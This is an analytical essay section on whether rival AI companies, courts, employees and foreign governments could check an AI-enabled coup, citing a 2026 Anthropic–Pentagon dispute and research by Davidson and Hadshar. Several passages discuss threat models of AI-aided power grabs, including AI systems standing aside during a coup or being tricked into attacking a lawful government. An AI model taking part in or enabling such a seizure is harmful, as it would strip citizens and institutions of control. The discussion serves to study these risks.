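Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in 2026 gives some idea of how such a disagreement can go, although it concerned limits on use, not a coup. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the events as an appeals court later described them. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused.

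In March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and President Trump banned its products across the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

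Within hours of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI may therefore have shared many of Anthropic's worries, but by giving the Pentagon a replacement, it still reduced what Anthropic could achieve by holding out.

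The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the military can still exclude Claude. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full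 court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The dispute supports Davidson's remark that a few companies would have a weak bargaining position with the executive. Davidson and colleagues had put some hope in contracts, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. Hegseth couldn't change Anthropic's terms, but he could punish the company and buy elsewhere. Close competition made this easier, since a sole supplier could have held out for longer. The rivalry that protects a state from a company's coup therefore also weakens each company's position against the state. Companies could avoid this by all insisting on the same limits. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar described a scenario in which a head of state grabs power while several evenly matched companies sell AI to the government, and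 blamed the power grab partly on the companies' failure to coordinate.

The appeals court's reasoning creates a further difficulty for Davidson's proposal to let one company's AI switch off another's robots. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained AI might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, and the proposal relies on AI being able to interrupt an operation. An army could still choose to install such a switch, but a supplier that insisted on one might look like a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk.

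A court did overrule the executive on several points, and ABC News reported in late September that its ruling was still in effect. Courts may be a better counterweight than competing companies because they have their own authority. But almost six months passed between the designation and Lin's decision. By then, a president deploying loyal robots might have had enough of them to ignore her.

### Who would decide inside a rival company

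More than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers competed with it. AI companies still need their staff, which gives the staff some influence over what the companies do. Davidson and colleagues expect that influence to change.

First, companies will probably restrict access to their most dangerous AI, even among their own staff. In 2025, many employees could still use powerful models with few safety guardrails. Heads of state, generals and chief executives might be able to demand exemptions. Second, researchers need access to powerful models only while they do the research. Once AI does it, perhaps only a company's senior leaders will have access, and they can also direct more computing power to their own projects.

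A president would then need to win over, frighten or buy off only the few people in charge of each company. These leaders could decide quickly, which is an advantage in an emergency, but their employees could no longer force them to act by threatening to strike or resign. Hadshar pointed out on 80,000 Hours that the executives of several evenly matched companies could also hold far too much power as a group. A plotter might then turn these rivals into partners by offering them a share of power.

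To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues recommend strong independent boards, and want employees to keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them. They would also share AI that is good at strategy with auditors, foreign governments and legislators from all parties. These measures would give more people the means to resist, but 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make a coup harder for a company but easier for officials.

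### Why able rivals might stand aside

Singh's account of coups as contests over expectations helps explain why rivals who could win might not fight. On AXRP, Davidson described a common tactic in which the plotters call the senior commanders together, announce that a coup is under way and that everyone in the room supports it, and wait. Some commanders may have agreed beforehand and others may have been vague. If nobody objects, each concludes that the others support the coup.

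A minority can therefore defeat a majority. Two-thirds of an army would easily beat the other third if the members of the larger group knew they were on the same side, but asking one another is dangerous. Suppose a commander would gain something by helping to defeat a coup, but would lose four times as much by resisting and failing. Resistance is then worth the risk only if its chance of success is above 80%, because at 80% the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). Several commanders could each put the chance at 60% and decide not to resist, even though together they would have won. The head of an AI company, who has a great deal to lose, faces much the same choice.

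Machines may stand aside even without these fears, because their instructions may have the same effect. In Davidson's example, the 10% of forces loyal to the coup's leaders succeed because the other 90% do nothing. Designers who don't trust AI to decide which side is right may be tempted to make inaction the default. Davidson and colleagues propose, among other rules, that AI should not take part in military coups, which is weaker than requiring AI to resist them. The rule would prevent AI from carrying out a coup if every system obeyed it, but if a tenth disobeyed, the rest could let them win without breaking the rule.

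A duty to resist is itself dangerous, because someone could trick AI systems into attacking a lawful government by persuading them that it was staging a coup. Davidson suggested that AI could instead predict how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges acted in good faith. That seems better than automatic inaction, though it works best when the law is reasonably clear. It would also have an advantage over human armies, because a plotter would find it much harder to make success look certain if everyone knew in advance that most of the AI systems would defend the constitution.

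Outside the army, too, people who would lose from a coup may fail to stop it. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, objected that almost nobody wants power to become extremely concentrated. The losers would include many rich and powerful people, and the staff of every AI company except the winner. Hadshar gave several reasons why they might fail to act together:

- Events may move too fast for institutions that developed at human speed.
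- People may not understand what is going on, especially if they have worse AI than the plotters or if the plotters mislead them deliberately.
- A possible war, unemployment or a dispute over rights for AI may take up their attention.
- Secret deals may look like ordinary corruption until it is too late.
- AI may make anyone who owns capital so rich that they accept the loss of political power.

The last reason matters most for rival companies, whose owners have plenty of capital. It is also the only one that would still apply if rivals saw the danger clearly and had time to respond. Hadshar thought elites would "fight tooth and nail" if the threat were obvious and nothing else seemed more urgent, which suggests she sees confusion as the larger problem.

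Davidson and colleagues are more hopeful. Nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power, so even powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards now. If they agree early that no small group should be able to take over, they may be able to hold each other to it later. By Singh's logic, such an agreement could help a great deal, because people are more willing to resist when they already expect others to. But the agreement has to define what counts as a violation. In an executive coup, each step has some legal excuse, and companies that all oppose dictatorship may still disagree about whether a particular military contract leads to one. The incentive to agree also weakens once it becomes clear who is ahead.

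### What armed rivals have done to coups

Many rulers counterbalance their army with presidential guards, militarised police or militias that are outside its command and could fight it. The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied this practice in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using case studies and data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had such forces. But the forces did not reliably deter attempts, and creating a new one could provoke an attempt because regular officers resented it. Counterbalancing also made a failed or disputed coup more likely to grow into a civil war.

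The first result supports the counterweight objection, but the second weakens that support. For illustration, if a counterweight halved the chance that a coup would succeed but increased the number of attempts by 50%, successful coups would fall by only a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). Cause and effect are also hard to separate in this kind of data, because rulers who already fear a coup have more reason to create a counterweight.

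The comparison with AI developers holds best for an army that runs on systems from two companies, each able to fight or disable the other's. A plotter who foresaw this might strike before the second company's systems arrived, much as resentful officers have moved against a new guard. If the plotter waited, the two halves of the army might fight each other. A rival that could resist would have to decide whether stopping the coup was worth a war, and a responsible one might give in.

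The comparison is poor in other cases. Unlike a presidential guard, an AI company normally has no weapons. Counterbalancing also protects the ruler, so it helps little when the ruler is the plotter. And armed rivals can become plotters. Filan brought up Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose mercenaries fought for Russia before marching towards Moscow and then giving up.

Davidson and colleagues cite De Bruin's book for their examples of coups by very small forces. Besides Dahomey and Ghana, they mention Gabon, where they say 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in 1963. The coup actually took place in February 1964, and it failed. French paratroopers flew in and restored M'Ba within two days, and he remained president until his death in 1967. In Gabon, then, a small force captured the president but could not keep power against a stronger outsider.

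The other two examples still support the claim that a small force can be enough. But more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and two of them can't show how often a small force wins. Both coups also took place in poor, recently independent states, whose armies and institutions differed greatly from those of an established democracy.

### Could foreign governments step in?

France could intervene in Gabon because it had troops nearby, a defence agreement with the government and little to fear from 150 soldiers. But whoever took power in a coup in the United States or China would probably also control that country's nuclear weapons. No foreign army could invade without risking a nuclear war, even if it had equally good AI.

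Foreign governments could still take less dangerous steps, such as refusing to recognise the new rulers, publishing evidence that much of the army opposed them, imposing sanctions, or giving the legislature and opposition access to capable AI. Countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines could stop exporting them. But existing data centres would keep running, so an embargo would mostly limit what the new rulers could build later. Publishing evidence of opposition within the army could have a faster effect if soldiers saw and believed it.

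Outsiders have more influence over countries that import their AI. Filan suggested on AXRP that AI companies could refuse to sell to states with a high risk of a coup. Davidson thought they might instead sell AI with guardrails against helping a leader seize power. He expected this to be complicated, because a surveillance state consists of many narrow tasks that each look harmless on their own. He also worried that a refusal would work only temporarily, since China would eventually develop powerful AI of its own and sell it to autocracies. This check would last only if all the main exporting countries cooperated, including those with little interest in protecting democracy.

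If the coup happens in the country that leads in AI, Davidson expects that the dictator could force that country's companies to charge other countries extortionate prices, because those countries would have no other source of powerful AI. At present, American companies compete for foreign customers, which keeps prices down. Foreign governments therefore have a strong interest in preventing an American coup, but they would be relying on American AI while trying to stop it.

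Another nuclear power might at least protect its own independence, which would keep the new rulers from controlling the whole world. But Davidson and colleagues suggest in a note that a country with superintelligent AI could develop weapons that change the balance of power as much as nuclear weapons did, or could stop other countries from building powerful AI. Foreign governments would then have to act before the leading country's advantage became that large, perhaps before they were sure a coup was under way.
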